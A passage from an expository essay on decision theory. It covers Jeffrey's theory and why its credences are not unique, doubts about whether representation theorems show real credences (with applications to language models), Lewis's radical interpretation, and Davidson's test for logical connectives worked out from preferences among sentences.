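for any numbers a, b, c and d that meet three requirements. ad − bc must be positive, which keeps the ranking in the same order. c des(X) + d must be positive for every X, which keeps the credences positive, and it must equal 1 for the tautology, which makes the credences add up to 1. The change to des is a fractional linear transformation. In Ramsey's theory c is always 0 and d is always 1, so the credences stay fixed and only the zero and unit of utility can change.

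If the tautology keeps a desirability of 0, then b = 0 and d = 1, and the formulas become P′(X) = P(X)[1 + c des(X)] and des′(X) = a des(X) / [1 + c des(X)]. Let A be the proposition that the applicant gets an offer. Taking a = 1 and c = 1/2 gives a more optimistic description of her.

| Proposition | Original credence | Original desirability | Optimistic credence | Optimistic desirability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
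| High-salary offer | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Low-salary offer | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Rejection, invited to reapply | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.1875 | −2/3 |
| Flat rejection | 0.25 | −1.5 | 0.0625 | −6 |
| Any offer (A) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| Any rejection (not-A) | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Both descriptions rank the six propositions in the same order, and both give the tautology a desirability of 0, since 0.75 × 2/3 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0. They also agree on every other comparison, as long as all her propositions have original desirabilities above −2. In the optimistic description, she is more confident of an offer, and a rejection would hurt her more. These changes cancel out because each proposition's credence times its desirability is the same in both descriptions.

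The two descriptions differ in more than their units. With a = 3/2 instead of 1, an offer has a desirability of 1 in both, but in the optimistic description a rejection has a desirability of −3 and her credence in an offer is still 0.75.

Some facts about her credences stay the same. Equally desirable propositions keep their relative probabilities. The probabilities of Leeds and Bristol go from 0.10 and 0.15 to 0.20 and 0.30, so their ratio is still 2:3. Any proposition exactly as desirable as the tautology keeps its credence, as the low-salary offer does. When two propositions are not equally desirable, even their order of probability can change. She originally thinks high-salary and low-salary offers equally likely, but in the optimistic description she thinks a high-salary offer twice as likely as a low-salary one.

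How far the credences can move depends on the utilities of the best and worst propositions. If no proposition has a utility above 2 or below −1.5 for the applicant, c must be between −1/2 and 2/3. Her preferences are therefore compatible with any credence between 1/4 and 5/6 in an offer.

### Making the credences unique

The credences are unique if desirability has no upper or lower bound. Any c other than 0 would then make 1 + c des(X) negative for some X, which would give X a negative credence. It is hard to see how an observer could establish that an agent's preferences are unbounded in this way. Unbounded preferences can't include a best or a worst proposition, but Broome notes that many bounded rankings also lack both. He also finds Jeffrey's exact test for unboundedness "intuitively opaque".

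The philosopher James Joyce proposed in 1999 that the observer should also use the agent's judgments about which of two propositions is more likely. If these judgments also meet certain conditions, her credences are unique, and so are her desirabilities apart from the choice of zero and unit. This is because two different probability functions on a set like Bolker's must disagree somewhere about which proposition is more likely, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* explain. In the applicant's case, one comparison would be enough. If she judges the two kinds of offer equally likely, then 0.25 × (1 + 2c) must equal 0.25, so c is 0 and the original description is correct.

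Joyce doesn't regard this as a repair, because he thinks we shouldn't expect reasonable conditions on preference to determine a person's beliefs. Someone who thinks beliefs have to show up in preferences can't accept his extra data so easily, and the Stanford Encyclopedia suggests this is one reason economists have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. Richard Bradley got the same uniqueness from preferences alone by adding conditional propositions, such as "if it rains, the match will be canceled", to the set.

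Jeffrey was content with this looseness. According to Joyce's article *Jeffrey, Richard Carl*, he thought that most beliefs and desires are imprecise anyway, and that a set of pairs of credence and desirability functions describes them better than a single pair. An observer still can't combine functions from different pairs. For example, the applicant's optimistic credences and her original desirabilities would together give the tautology a desirability of about 0.81 instead of 0.

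### The gain and the cost compared with Ramsey

One of Ramsey's gambles could distinguish the two descriptions of the applicant. Suppose a fair coin decides her application, and she gets a high-salary offer on heads and a flat rejection on tails. On the original desirabilities, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × (−1.5) = 0.25, so she should prefer it to a low-salary offer. On the optimistic desirabilities, it is worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−6) = −2.5, so she should prefer the low-salary offer. Jeffrey's data include only the news that she will get "a high-salary offer or a flat rejection", and its value depends on her own credences in the two replies. That news is worth 0.25 in the original description and about 0.22 in the optimistic one, so she prefers it to a low-salary offer in both.

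In exchange, the applicant never has to suppose that a coin controls an employer's decision, so she can keep all her actual beliefs about what causes what. Broome reports that Jeffrey considered this the main advantage of his theory. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* defends the theory on similar grounds, adding that an agent can have credences about her own acts and never has to rank anything she considers impossible. The advantage is smaller if Bradley is right that Ramsey's agent only has to say what she would prefer if the gambles were reliable. If she can say that, her preferences among a few imaginary gambles determine what Jeffrey's method leaves undetermined.

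Jeffrey's method isn't closer to observed behavior either. The applicant can't choose to receive an offer, so an observer will usually have to ask which news she would prefer. Even when someone can choose, her choice may not match her preferences about news. Broome illustrates this with a prisoner's dilemma between twins. If both act nicely they get 5 each, if both act nastily they get 1 each, and if only one is nasty, that twin gets 7 and the other gets 0. Suppose one twin cares only about her own payoff and has a credence of 0.9 that her sister will act as she does. The news that she will act nicely is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 0 = 4.5 to her, and the news that she will act nastily is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6. But her act doesn't influence her sister's, and she gets more by being nasty whatever her sister does, so she may choose to be nasty.

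Broome concludes that she should act nastily, and that Jeffrey's theory is better as an account of what is good for her than of what she should do. Causal decision theorists, who hold that agents should consider only what their acts bring about, agree that she should act nastily. Joyce argues that even their theory needs Jeffrey's as its basic account of desire. What an observer should infer from her choice depends on which theory she follows. If she acts nastily for the causal reason but the observer treats her choice as a preference about news, the observer will conclude that her credence in a matching act is below 7/11 (about 0.64) when it is actually 0.9.

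## Whether fitting the choices shows that the credences are real

An observer who assumes the wrong decision rule will calculate the wrong credences. But suppose an agent's preferences pass every check in Savage's theory. It is then tempting to argue as follows:

1. The agent's preferences meet the theorem's conditions.
2. So we can describe the agent as maximizing expected utility, and only one probability function, P, fits that description.
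3. So P gives the agent's credences.

Savage's theorem proves the step from 1 to 2, although in Jeffrey's theory many probability functions would fit. Neither theorem supports the step to 3. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, point out that we can describe a bank machine as a human teller with a tireless work ethic, but that doesn't make it one. The argument needs an extra premise, which they call Representation Accuracy: if a unique pair of credences and utilities fits an agent's preferences, the agent really has them. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems give no indication that the agent really has these credences and utilities.

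Meacham and Weisberg imagine that Sherlock Holmes, who maximizes expected utility, is hit on the head. The blow gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences as they were. He is now confident that a certain plan will endanger Irene Adler, and he wants her in danger, yet he prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem still assigns him his old credences. Someone might object that no mind could be in this state. Meacham and Weisberg answer that this objection relies on a further claim about how credences and preferences are connected, which needs its own defense.

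### A different measure of belief

In 2000, the philosopher Lyle Zynda published a rival to the standard description that replaces P with a belief function b = 9P + 1, which runs from 1 to 10. This isn't a probability function, since a contradiction gets 1 instead of 0. The agent also follows a different rule, which amounts to weighting each utility by b − 1. Because b − 1 equals 9P, every option's total is nine times its expected utility, so the options stay in the same order.

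For example, an agent with a credence of 0.6 in an event has a b of 6.4 for the event and 4.6 for its not happening. Subtracting 1 from each gives weights of 5.4 and 3.6. A bet that wins two units if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't then has a value of 5.4 × 2 − 3.6 × 1 = 7.2, which is nine times its expected utility of 0.8. Both values are positive, so the agent accepts the bet on either description.

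This looks like a change of scale, as from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but other rivals are harder to dismiss. Suppose we square the credences, so that the agent believes in the event to degree 0.36 and in its not happening to degree 0.16, and weights each utility by the square root of the corresponding degree of belief. The weights are 0.6 and 0.4 again, so all its choices are the same. We can't use the theorem to decide whether the agent is 60% confident, or 36% confident and inclined to give its beliefs too much weight, because the theorem proves only that P is unique among probability functions combined with the expected utility rule. *Realism and representations in decision theory* treats as an open question for realists whether such rivals are different psychological models or different notations for the same one.

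Zynda suggested that they are the same, and that only what all the rivals share is real. The rivals match on which of two propositions the agent thinks more likely, but not on how much more likely. Meacham and Weisberg object that we also need the sizes of the differences. You would immediately stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 rather than on George W. Bush being an alien, but you might hesitate between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The natural explanation is that the gap in confidence is large in the first case and small in the second.

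Even if Zynda is right, an observer may learn more from the choices than this suggests. Suppose the agent thinks the event exactly as likely as drawing one of 60 chosen tickets from a fair lottery of 100. Squaring all its credences keeps these two equal, so the observer can report that the agent treats the event like a 60-in-100 draw, whether the original or the squared credences are right. That is enough to predict its bets, but it doesn't show how strongly the agent believes that either will happen.

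### The same choices with different probabilities

A second kind of rival keeps ordinary probabilities and the expected utility rule but lets the value of a prize depend on the state in which the agent receives it. Suppose a farmer choosing insurance has a credence of 0.5 that next year will bring a drought rather than normal weather. An extra dollar is worth 3 units to her in a drought, when she would have to buy feed, and 1 unit in a normal year. The first row of the table describes her, and the other two rows change her credence and adjust her utilities to compensate.

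| Credence in drought | Value of a dollar in a drought | Value of a dollar in a normal year | Policy paying $100 in a drought | Policy paying $200 in a normal year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 3 | 1 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 2 | 150 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 6 | 2/3 | 150 | 100 |

The last two columns give expected utilities, and they match in every row. They would match for any other policy too, because expected utility depends only on the product of each state's probability and the value of money in that state. An observer can therefore multiply the probability of each state by any positive number, rescale the probabilities to add up to 1, and divide each state's utilities by the total factor by which its probability changed.

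Savage's assumption that a prize is worth the same in every state selects the middle row, which gives the farmer a credence of 0.75. Her preferences don't reveal that this is wrong, because a drought triples the value of every prize, so every test gives the same number. In the hot chocolate case, an observer could detect the error by repeating the test with cash and getting a different answer, provided that cash is worth the same on hot and cold days.

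As with the job applicant, one of Ramsey's imaginary gambles could tell the rows apart, which the farmer's real insurance choices can't do. We could ask her to imagine that a fair coin will decide the weather, with heads bringing a drought and tails a normal year, and then ask whether she would rather have an extra $100 on heads or an extra $300 on tails. She is indifferent in the first row, prefers the $300 in the second, and prefers the $100 in the third.

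### Using the theorem to define credence

Meacham and Weisberg also consider whether the theorem could explain what credences are. They find problems whether the supposed link between P and credence is an empirical claim or a definition.

As a claim about actual people, the link conflicts with the evidence. Allais's subjects violate Savage's conditions, and everyday behavior is also hard to fit. Many people will drive across town to pay $40 instead of $50 for groceries, but not to pay $2,285 instead of $2,295 for a computer, although the trip saves $10 both times. Perhaps they enjoy getting a proportionally large discount. But if an observer adjusts the utilities to fit every impulse and habit, utility becomes whatever part of preference belief doesn't account for, and no longer explains anything.

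A more modest claim is that expected utility theory is approximately true of people. Meacham and Weisberg reply that other theories at the same level of abstraction, such as cumulative prospect theory, predict human choices better. We already knew the things expected utility theory gets roughly right, such as that people stake more on what they are more confident of. A still more modest claim is that P would be a person's credence function if their preferences met the conditions. There is no evidence for or against this, because psychologists have never studied such a person, and preferences could come to meet the conditions in many ways.

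We could instead define credences as whatever the theorem assigns. Most people would then have none, because their preferences violate the theorem's conditions. The advice to maximize expected utility would also be pointless, since anyone with credences in this sense already follows it.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek raise a different problem in *What Are Degrees of Belief?* (2007). They imagine a Zen monk who has opinions, some firmer than others, about which mountain he is seeing, but who is indifferent among all things, so he has credences but no preferences. An observer who offers him bets will learn only that he is indifferent, which is consistent with any credence function if all outcomes have the same utility. Eriksson and Hájek conclude that we shouldn't define credence through preference, and should instead treat it as a basic concept in the theory of belief and decision.

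A defender of Ramsey could say that the monk's credences consist in how he would bet if he came to want something. That may be true, but then the evidence comes from choices he would make with desires he doesn't have, and acquiring those desires might change his beliefs. Similarly, a language model that places no value on points could still treat some events as more likely than others.

### Whether simplicity selects the right description

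Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by asking which is simpler or explains more. P is simpler than the squared function. With P, the credence in "rain or snow" is the sum of the two credences if rain and snow can't both happen, while with squares the agent has to take two square roots, add them and square the result. This is a good reason to use P, but it would be a reason to think P true only if the two functions described different states of mind, and Zynda denied that they do.

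Choosing the simplest row gives the wrong credence for the farmer. The middle row is the simplest because it needs only one value for a dollar, but her real credence is in the first row. Explanatory power is a better guide because it takes into account evidence besides her choices. If drought has struck in half the years she has farmed, and she calls next year a toss-up, a credence of 0.5 explains more than 0.75 does. However, wider evidence can also count against expected utility theory itself, as prospect theory's success with human choices shows.

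### Lewis's constraints on belief and desire

In *Radical Interpretation*, the philosopher David Lewis (1974) imagined an observer who knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including his history and how he would behave in other circumstances, and asked how these facts determine what Karl believes, wants and means.

Lewis's Rationalization Principle requires Karl's behavior to have the greatest expected utility, given the beliefs and desires the observer assigns him. On its own, the principle excludes very little, because any option maximizes expected utility for some credences and utilities. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* raises the related worry that anything Karl does might trivially confirm Lewis's principles.

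The Principle of Charity is meant to exclude more. It requires Karl to believe and want what he ought to, by the observer's standards. To allow for Karl's different experiences, Lewis asked for a single method of learning that would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs, and from Karl's evidence to roughly his. He also asked for a single set of basic values that would lead from our beliefs to roughly our desires, and from Karl's beliefs to roughly his desires. Lewis's four other principles connect these attitudes to Karl's language, for example by requiring that the sentences he is disposed to utter normally express his beliefs.

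An observer who applies the principle of charity will choose the right row for the farmer. Most people who had seen a drought every other year would have a credence of about 0.5 in a drought, and most would value money more after losing a crop. But charity doesn't rule out the squared credences, because the observer's own credences could be squared in the same way, and the farmer's would still resemble them.

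Elliott (2021), in *Representation Theorems and Radical Interpretation*, defends Lewis's later view that evidence and choices together don't settle what someone believes and desires. Suppose the farmer had started out expecting droughts to become more common. The same weather records could then have led her to a credence of 0.75, and suitable utilities would produce the same insurance choices. Lewis's solution was to rule out some systems of belief and desire as ineligible, however well they fit. An observer who excludes the farmer's odd starting point in this way infers a credence of 0.5, but that inference depends on the exclusion as well as on her evidence and choices.

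According to Elliott, Savage's theorem seems to contradict this only because of how it represents choices. Lewis's data are physical movements, so they include the path Karl's fingers follow but not his signing a check. Savage's data are acts labeled with an outcome for every state. An observer who records that someone chose "$100 if it rains" has assumed that the person understood the offer in those terms. An observer makes the same assumption about a language model when it prints "accept" after a description of a bet and they record that it accepted the bet.

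Charity is harder to apply to a model than to Karl. The observer has to decide whether the model's evidence is its training text, the prompt, or both. Lewis admitted that even Karl's training may have changed his basic values, and that he might, for example, have learned to like raw eel. A model's training differs from ours far more than Karl's does. An observer who assumes that the model shares our basic values can't then use the result to find out whether it does. Later work on irrational planners proved that the difficulty grows if the observer also has to work out how rationally the agent plans.

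### Denying that there is a further fact

An interpretationist can deny that real credences require anything more than the best interpretation. Lewis (1983) took a similar position in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, writing that the best scheme for interpreting a being's physical states is "ipso facto correct". If several schemes tie for best, the being's attitudes are indeterminate where those schemes conflict. If nothing in the farmer's history, speech or hypothetical choices separated the three rows, there would be no fact about her credence in a drought. An extra dollar in a drought would still count three times as much in her decisions as one in a normal year, because all three rows agree on that.

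This gives a plausible answer about Holmes. If he now expects to hear that Adler has been hurt and is surprised to see her safe, his wider behavior reveals the change, and the observer went wrong by considering only his preferences. If he would speak, learn and react exactly as before, the interpretationist can deny that he has Moriarty's credences. Critics will find that hard to accept if they think credences are hidden causes that could change while everything else stayed the same.

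The position also avoids making the advice to maximize expected utility pointless. Lewis required beliefs and desires to conform to his principles only "more or less", so people can have credences and still sometimes act against them. However, "more or less" is no more exact a standard than Goldstein and Lederman's "sufficiently well".

The monk's case needs a different answer. In his postscripts, Lewis judges a scheme by how well it works for a whole kind of being. He compares this to interpreting a mass-produced calculator. If a certain electrical state normally stores a particular number in register 17, a defective calculator in that state still has that number in register 17, even if the state no longer has its usual effects. Similarly, the monk's brain states may be credences because states like them guide other people's choices. This works only if monks are rare, since Lewis held that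 a state can't usually fail to play the role that defines it. If no copy of a language model cared about points, and no related model did either, there would be no normal cases to compare the model with.

### What each reading of credence requires from a language model

The step from 2 to 3 is true by definition on the behaviorist reading, which treats credences as a summary of choices, but on the mentalist reading it needs evidence about what causes the choices. Keeling and Street argue that AI researchers usually have the mentalist reading in mind when they attribute confidence to language models. Those researchers cite stated confidence and repeated answers instead of consistent choices, and they hope to learn how the model processes information, which they couldn't learn from a summary of its choices.

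A behaviorist needs choices that one set of credences and utilities can explain. Savage's conditions concern infinitely many options, but *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews 2026) recommends a test by Federico Echenique and Kota Saito that works on a finite set of choices. The researcher gives the model a budget to spend on claims that each pay a dollar in one state, and repeats this at different prices. The model passes if all its purchases fit a single set of credences and a single utility function on which each extra dollar is worth no more than the last.

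Suppose a claim that pays if it rains costs 60 cents, one that pays if it stays dry costs 40 cents, and the model buys more of the rain claims. If each extra dollar is worth no more to the model than the last, as assumed here, it would do this only if its credence in rain were at least 0.6. In a second round, both claims cost 50 cents and the model buys more of the dry ones, which requires a credence in rain of at most 0.5. No credence satisfies both conditions, so the model fails. If the second round had instead priced rain at 80 cents and dry at 20, and the model had bought more dry claims, any credence from 0.6 to 0.8 would fit both rounds.

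Andrews found no published test of this kind on language models as of August 2026. If a model passed, no further test of the same purchases could show it to be irrational by this standard. Passing would not rule out the farmer's problem, because the test assumes that a dollar is worth the same in every state. Echenique and Saito have a version without that assumption, but purchases that pass it fit any credences above 0, because the utilities can be adjusted to compensate.

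Andrews also proposes training models to reduce such violations. That could produce the kind of agent Meacham and Weisberg thought too remote to study, one whose choices nearly always meet the conditions. A mentalist would still want to know why the choices meet them, because a program that looked up its purchases in a table of consistent answers would meet them too, even if nothing in the table represented how likely rain is.

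Mentalists therefore look for capabilities that credences would explain better than anything else does. Keeling and Street consider models that find their way around a simulated space using text commands and then describe its layout. Credences about the space might explain this, but so might statistical patterns in language about space. Keeling and Street find somewhat better evidence in experiments with probes, small networks that researchers train to predict something from a model's internal activity. Probes can predict better than chance whether a statement is true, so the activity carries information about truth.

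That still leaves open whether the state is a belief, since a desire whose strength happened to track the truth would give the same result. It also leaves open whether the state comes in degrees, as a credence does, since a state can separate true statements from false ones without doing so. To settle both questions, researchers could look for an internal quantity that rises with evidence for a claim, and then change it directly. If it were a credence, raising it should make the model accept bets on the claim at worse odds and make its forecasts more confident, without affecting its choices among outcomes that are certain. The test could succeed even with a model that is indifferent to points and bets at random, as long as the change still affected its forecasts and reasoning.

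## Davidson's method of interpreting a speaker from preferences among sentences

Ramsey's and Jeffrey's methods both assume that the agent understands her options as the observer does. If she understands the word "rain" differently, her bets on "rain" and her preference for "rain" over "sun" are not evidence of her attitudes toward rain. Donald Davidson, who had run choice experiments, thought that experimental results had repeatedly cast doubt on this assumption. He therefore treated meaning as a third unknown, alongside credence and utility, and looked for evidence that could determine all three.

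Davidson developed the method in "Toward a Unified Theory of Meaning and Action" (1980), "A New Basis for Decision Theory" (1985) and "The Structure and Content of Truth" (1990). A revised version of the first paper appears in his *Problems of Rationality* (2004).

### Why assent is not enough

Davidson started from the work of the philosopher W. V. Quine, who asked how a linguist could translate an unknown language. Quine took as evidence which sentences speakers assent to and in what circumstances. But people assent to a sentence partly because of what they take it to mean and partly because of what they believe. Suppose a speaker assents to "kava tola" whenever someone puts a pot of coffee on the table. The sentence may mean that the coffee is ready or, if she regularly mistakes coffee for tea, that the tea is ready. Quine's solution was a principle of charity, like the one Lewis later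 used, under which the linguist avoids translations that attribute obviously false beliefs to speakers.

Davidson accepted this but thought yes-or-no assent reveals too little about sentences that no one can check by looking. To interpret those, we need to know what the speaker counts as evidence for them. For example, if she comes to accept a sentence that means there is a patter on the roof, she should become more confident of the sentence that means it is raining. We therefore need her credences, which we can infer using decision theory only if we already know what her options mean to her. So neither the theory of meaning nor decision theory can come first.

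Davidson also objected that assent has no direct connection with action. A speaker who nods may agree or may only want to be polite, and we can't tell which without assuming something about her aims.

### Preferring a sentence true

Davidson's basic evidence is a speaker's preference for one sentence being true rather than another, and the events that cause that preference. We can record that she would rather "kava tola" be true than "runo tola" without understanding either. Her preference depends on what the sentences mean to her, how much she values the situations they describe, and how likely she thinks those situations are if the sentences are true.

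Preferring one sentence true to another is a fairly complicated mental attitude, so it may seem an odd choice for someone who wants to avoid assuming what he is trying to find out. Davidson replied that he was only trying to avoid attitudes that we have to identify by their content. A woman may want to meet the mayor without wanting to meet her neighbor, even if the mayor is her neighbor, because she may not know they are the same person. Whether a report of her desire is true therefore depends on how we describe the person she wants to meet. Preferring one sentence true to another is a relation between a person and two sentences, and it holds however we describe the sentences. Philosophers call such a relation extensional.

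We would still need a way to detect these preferences. Rabinowicz complains that Davidson never explains how to do this, or how to tell where one sentence ends and another begins. Davidson thought we could recognize a bad method of detection because the preferences it produced would make no sense when we applied the theory. Researchers who ask language models to rank outcomes also present them with pairs of sentences, but they usually take the meanings for granted.

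The interpreter first identifies the speaker's words for "not", "and" and "or", because Jeffrey's method depends only on how propositions combine. For instance, Jeffrey's averaging rule relates the desirability of "s or t" to those of s and t, whatever s and t mean. The interpreter can then calculate the speaker's credences and desirabilities for simple sentences before assigning meanings to those sentences. Davidson also had to assume that the speaker ranks logically equivalent sentences equally.

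### Two tests that failed

Davidson first looked for a word meaning "neither … nor", because we can define all the other truth-functional connectives from it. A connective is truth-functional if the truth of the whole sentence depends only on the truth of its parts. For example, "neither p nor p" means "not p", and "neither not p nor not q" means "both p and q". Let ∘ be an unknown word that joins two sentences. Davidson proposed that ∘ means "neither … nor" if, for all p and q, the speaker prefers p to q exactly when she prefers q ∘ q to p ∘ p. On this reading of ∘, someone who prefers p to q should prefer "not q" to "not p".

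That principle is false for the kind of preference Jeffrey described. Suppose an employee has a credence of 0.1 that she will get a bonus and 0.9 that she will get a raise. She thinks the two are independent and values each at one unit. News of the bonus is worth 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 to her, and news of the raise is worth 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, so she prefers the bonus. But news that she won't get the bonus is worth 0.9, while news that she won't get the raise is worth 0.1. She therefore prefers "no bonus" to "no raise", whereas the principle requires the reverse.

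Davidson knew that the principle could fail, and hoped to restrict the test to sentences that the speaker considers independent. The employee's case shows that this restriction isn't enough. We also couldn't tell from her preferences which sentences she considers independent. Rabinowicz reports a proof by the philosopher Isaac Levi that if two sentences are independent on one set of credences that fits a Jeffrey ranking, they are dependent on infinitely many others that also fit. The employee's ranking also fits credences of 0.145 in the bonus, 0.945 in the raise and 0.135 in both, whereas independence would require about 0.137 in both. Levi suggested that we might use charity to select the right credences, but Rabinowicz answers that we can't apply charity until we have credences to compare with our own.

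The test also cannot distinguish a word meaning "not both" from one meaning "neither … nor", because "not both p and p" and "neither p nor p" both mean "not p".

In a 1979 lecture in Oslo, Davidson proposed that ∘ means the exclusive "or" ("one or the other but not both") if, whenever the speaker prefers p to q, she ranks p ∘ q no higher than p and no lower than q. The Swedish logician Stig Kanger showed him that this is also wrong. Rabinowicz gives an example with three equally likely possibilities worth 0, 2 and 3, which we can imagine as a wheel stopping on red, blue or green.

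| Sentence | Stops that make it true | Desirability |
|---|---|---|
| p: "red or blue" | 0, 2 | 1 |
| q: "red or green" | 0, 3 | 1.5 |
| Exactly one of p and q | 2, 3 | 2.5 |

The exclusive disjunction is better than each of its parts because it rules out red, the worst result, which both parts allow. The averaging rule doesn't apply because p and q can both be true.

In a 1980 note, Kanger proved how restrictive Davidson's principle is. Suppose the principle holds and a speaker prefers p to q. Then "exactly one of p and q" must rank level with p or with q. If it ranked below p, we could apply the principle again to p and "exactly one of p and q". Exactly one of those two is true just when q is true, so q would have to rank at least as high as "exactly one of p and q". But the first application required "exactly one of p and q" to rank at least as high as q, so they are level. The same reasoning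 applies to "not p" and "not q". Exactly one of them is true just when exactly one of p and q is, so "exactly one of p and q" must also rank level with "not p" or "not q". So at least two of p, q, "not p" and "not q" must be level. On the wheel they are worth 1, 1.5, 3 and 2, so no speaker with these preferences could satisfy the principle.

### The test for "not both"

Davidson's final test looks for "not both", which logicians call the Sheffer stroke. As with "neither … nor", we can define every other truth-functional connective from it. If ∘ means "not both", then p ∘ p means "not p", and q ∘ (q ∘ q) means "not both q and not q", which is always true. Jeffrey's averaging rule makes the desirability of a tautology an average of those of p and "not p", so these can't both be better than the tautology or both be worse. That gives us the first of three conditions, stated here in Rabinowicz's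 slightly simplified form:

1. For all p and q, if p ranks above q ∘ (q ∘ q), then p ∘ p ranks no higher than q ∘ (q ∘ q). If p ranks below it, p ∘ p ranks no lower.
2. For some p and q, p ∘ p and q ∘ q don't rank level.
3. For some p and q, p ranks at least as high as q ∘ (q ∘ q).

Davidson at first used only condition 1. He added condition 2 in 1990, and claimed that no other truth-functional connective would pass both. Rabinowicz found two more that would, and added condition 3 to exclude them. They pass the first two conditions because they make q ∘ (q ∘ q) a contradiction. Jeffrey leaves contradictions out of the ranking, so nothing ranks above or below q ∘ (q ∘ q), and condition 1 does not exclude the two connectives.

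| Meaning of ∘ | p ∘ p | q ∘ (q ∘ q) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not both | Not p | Tautology | Passes |
| And | p | q | Fails condition 1 |
| If … then | Tautology | Tautology | Fails condition 2 |
| Always true | Tautology | Tautology | Fails condition 2 |
| Neither … nor | Not p | Contradiction | Fails condition 3 |
| Always false | Contradiction | Contradiction | Fails condition 3 |

Accounts differ on when Davidson found the test. Rabinowicz later wrote that Davidson presented it in lectures at Uppsala in the spring of 1980, but Rabinowicz and Österberg (1980) reported in *Donald Davidson i Uppsala* that Davidson had not yet found a way to identify the connectives.

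### From connectives to credences

Now suppose we have identified the speaker's word for "not". If the tautology has a desirability of 0, the averaging rule requires the desirabilities of s and "not s", weighted by her credences, to add up to 0. Her credence in s is therefore

P(s) = −des(not s) / [des(s) − des(not s)].

Suppose "kava tola" and "runo tola" each have a desirability of 1 for the speaker, and their negations have desirabilities of −1 and −3. Her credence is then 1/2 in "kava tola" and 3/4 in "runo tola". Even without these numbers, her ranking would show that she thinks "runo tola" more likely. The two sentences are equally good news, but she would be more disappointed to learn that "runo tola" was false. Since the desirabilities of a sentence and its negation, weighted by her credences, must sum to zero, she must think "runo tola" less likely to be false.

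The method inherits the looseness of Jeffrey's theory. Other credences would fit the same ranking, although the ratio between these two would still be 2:3. Davidson welcomed this because he expected a similar looseness in interpreting language, where we can change the meanings we assign to a speaker's words if we make compensating changes to the beliefs we assign her. He compared choosing between such interpretations to choosing between grams and ounces. But this comparison understates the problem. The job applicant's preferences were compatible with any credence in an offer from 1/4 to 5/6, and two people with credences of 1/4 and 5/6 disagree about how likely the offer is.

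### From credences to meanings

At this point we know how confident the speaker is of each sentence but not what any simple sentence means. We can learn more of her grammar from patterns in her credences. If she accepts "a = b" and "a is F", for example, she should also accept "b is F", which helps us find her sign for identity.

Next we look at what causes her credences to change. If her credence in "kava tola" goes up when the coffee is ready and down when it isn't, we can tentatively conclude that the sentence is true if and only if the coffee is ready. Davidson wanted the interpreter to build these conclusions into a theory of truth like the one the logician Alfred Tarski developed for formal languages. The theory would have a finite number of rules for the speaker's words, which together would give the conditions under which any of her sentences is true.

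We can use conditional credences to interpret sentences about less observable matters. Suppose her credence is 0.2 in a sentence we have interpreted as "there is a patter on the roof", 0.3 in an unknown sentence, and 0.18 that both are true. Her credence in the unknown sentence given the patter is then 0.18 / 0.2 = 0.9, three times her unconditional credence in it. The unknown sentence may therefore mean that it is raining, though other evidence could still show that it is about something else that patters, such as hail.

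Charity guides all of these steps. Davidson thought agreement between speaker and interpreter matters more on general laws than on particular cases, and more on what anyone can see than on what people have to infer. He thought we couldn't interpret a speaker at all without charity, so he didn't regard it as generosity. Rabinowicz and Österberg report that in Uppsala he proposed renaming it the principle of unavoidable charity, or of rational accommodation.

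This stage is hard to carry out on a machine that communicates only by text. In "Turing's Test" (1990), another essay in *Problems of Rationality*, Davidson discussed Alan Turing's proposal to decide whether a computer thinks by comparing its typed answers with a person's. He objected that the answers might show a command of grammar but couldn't show that the computer meant anything by them. An interpreter would also have to see which things in a shared world caused the answers. We can change a text-only language model's prompt to say that the coffee is ready, but the cause we observe is then another sentence, and we have to assume what it means to the model.

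### Whether the method can get started

Even with all three conditions, the "not both" test excludes only other truth-functional connectives. Rabinowicz points out that a word meaning "it is impossible that both" or "it is improbable that both" might also pass. We could rule these out if we also knew which sentences the speaker holds true and which false. For example, someone who thinks it isn't raining in Oslo should accept "not both: it is raining in Oslo and the trams are late", but needn't think the combination impossible. According to a review of *Truth & Predication*, which reprints Davidson's 1990 lectures, he did use consistency among the sentences a speaker assents to as a guide to her logical words.

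Rabinowicz nevertheless describes the later theory as relying on preferences alone, and suggests two possible reasons. Using one source of data is more elegant than using two, and the relation between holding a sentence true and having a credence in it is unclear. For example, if holding a sentence true meant having a credence of at least 0.85 in it, someone with a credence of 0.9 in each of two independent sentences would hold both true but not their conjunction, in which her credence is 0.81.

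The method is also circular. The "not both" test works only if the speaker's preferences follow Jeffrey's rules, but we can't check that they do until we have identified the connectives in which those rules are stated. For example, a speaker might rank every sentence by the best result it allows. On the wheel, she would rank "red or blue" at 2, and both "red or green" and "blue or green" at 3. Her word for "not both" would pass all three conditions, even though her ranking doesn't depend on how likely any result is.

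Rabinowicz thinks Davidson could answer both objections by treating the translation as a hypothesis. We assume that some word means "not both", work out the other connectives, and see whether the speaker's whole ranking obeys Jeffrey's rules. If it doesn't, we try another word, and eventually another kind of evidence. This would detect the speaker who considers only the best result, because averaging requires her to rank "blue or green" strictly below "green", but she ranks them equally.

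However, a failed check doesn't show which assumption was wrong. Rabinowicz describes someone who prefers a certain million dollars to a 90% chance of five million. If she thinks the two prospects equally likely, learning that she will get one or the other leaves her with a 5% chance of nothing. She may like that less than the 90% chance of five million, reasoning that if she has to run some risk, she might as well run a larger one for a larger prize. Her preferences then violate averaging, and an interpreter who had translated all her connectives correctly might conclude that the translation was wrong.

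### Too few sentences

Rabinowicz thinks a more serious problem is that no language has enough sentences for Bolker's theorem, which needs a set that is both atomless and complete. He prints a proof by Sten Lindström that assumes a certain infinite conjunction would be consistent. We can prove the same result without that assumption by counting.

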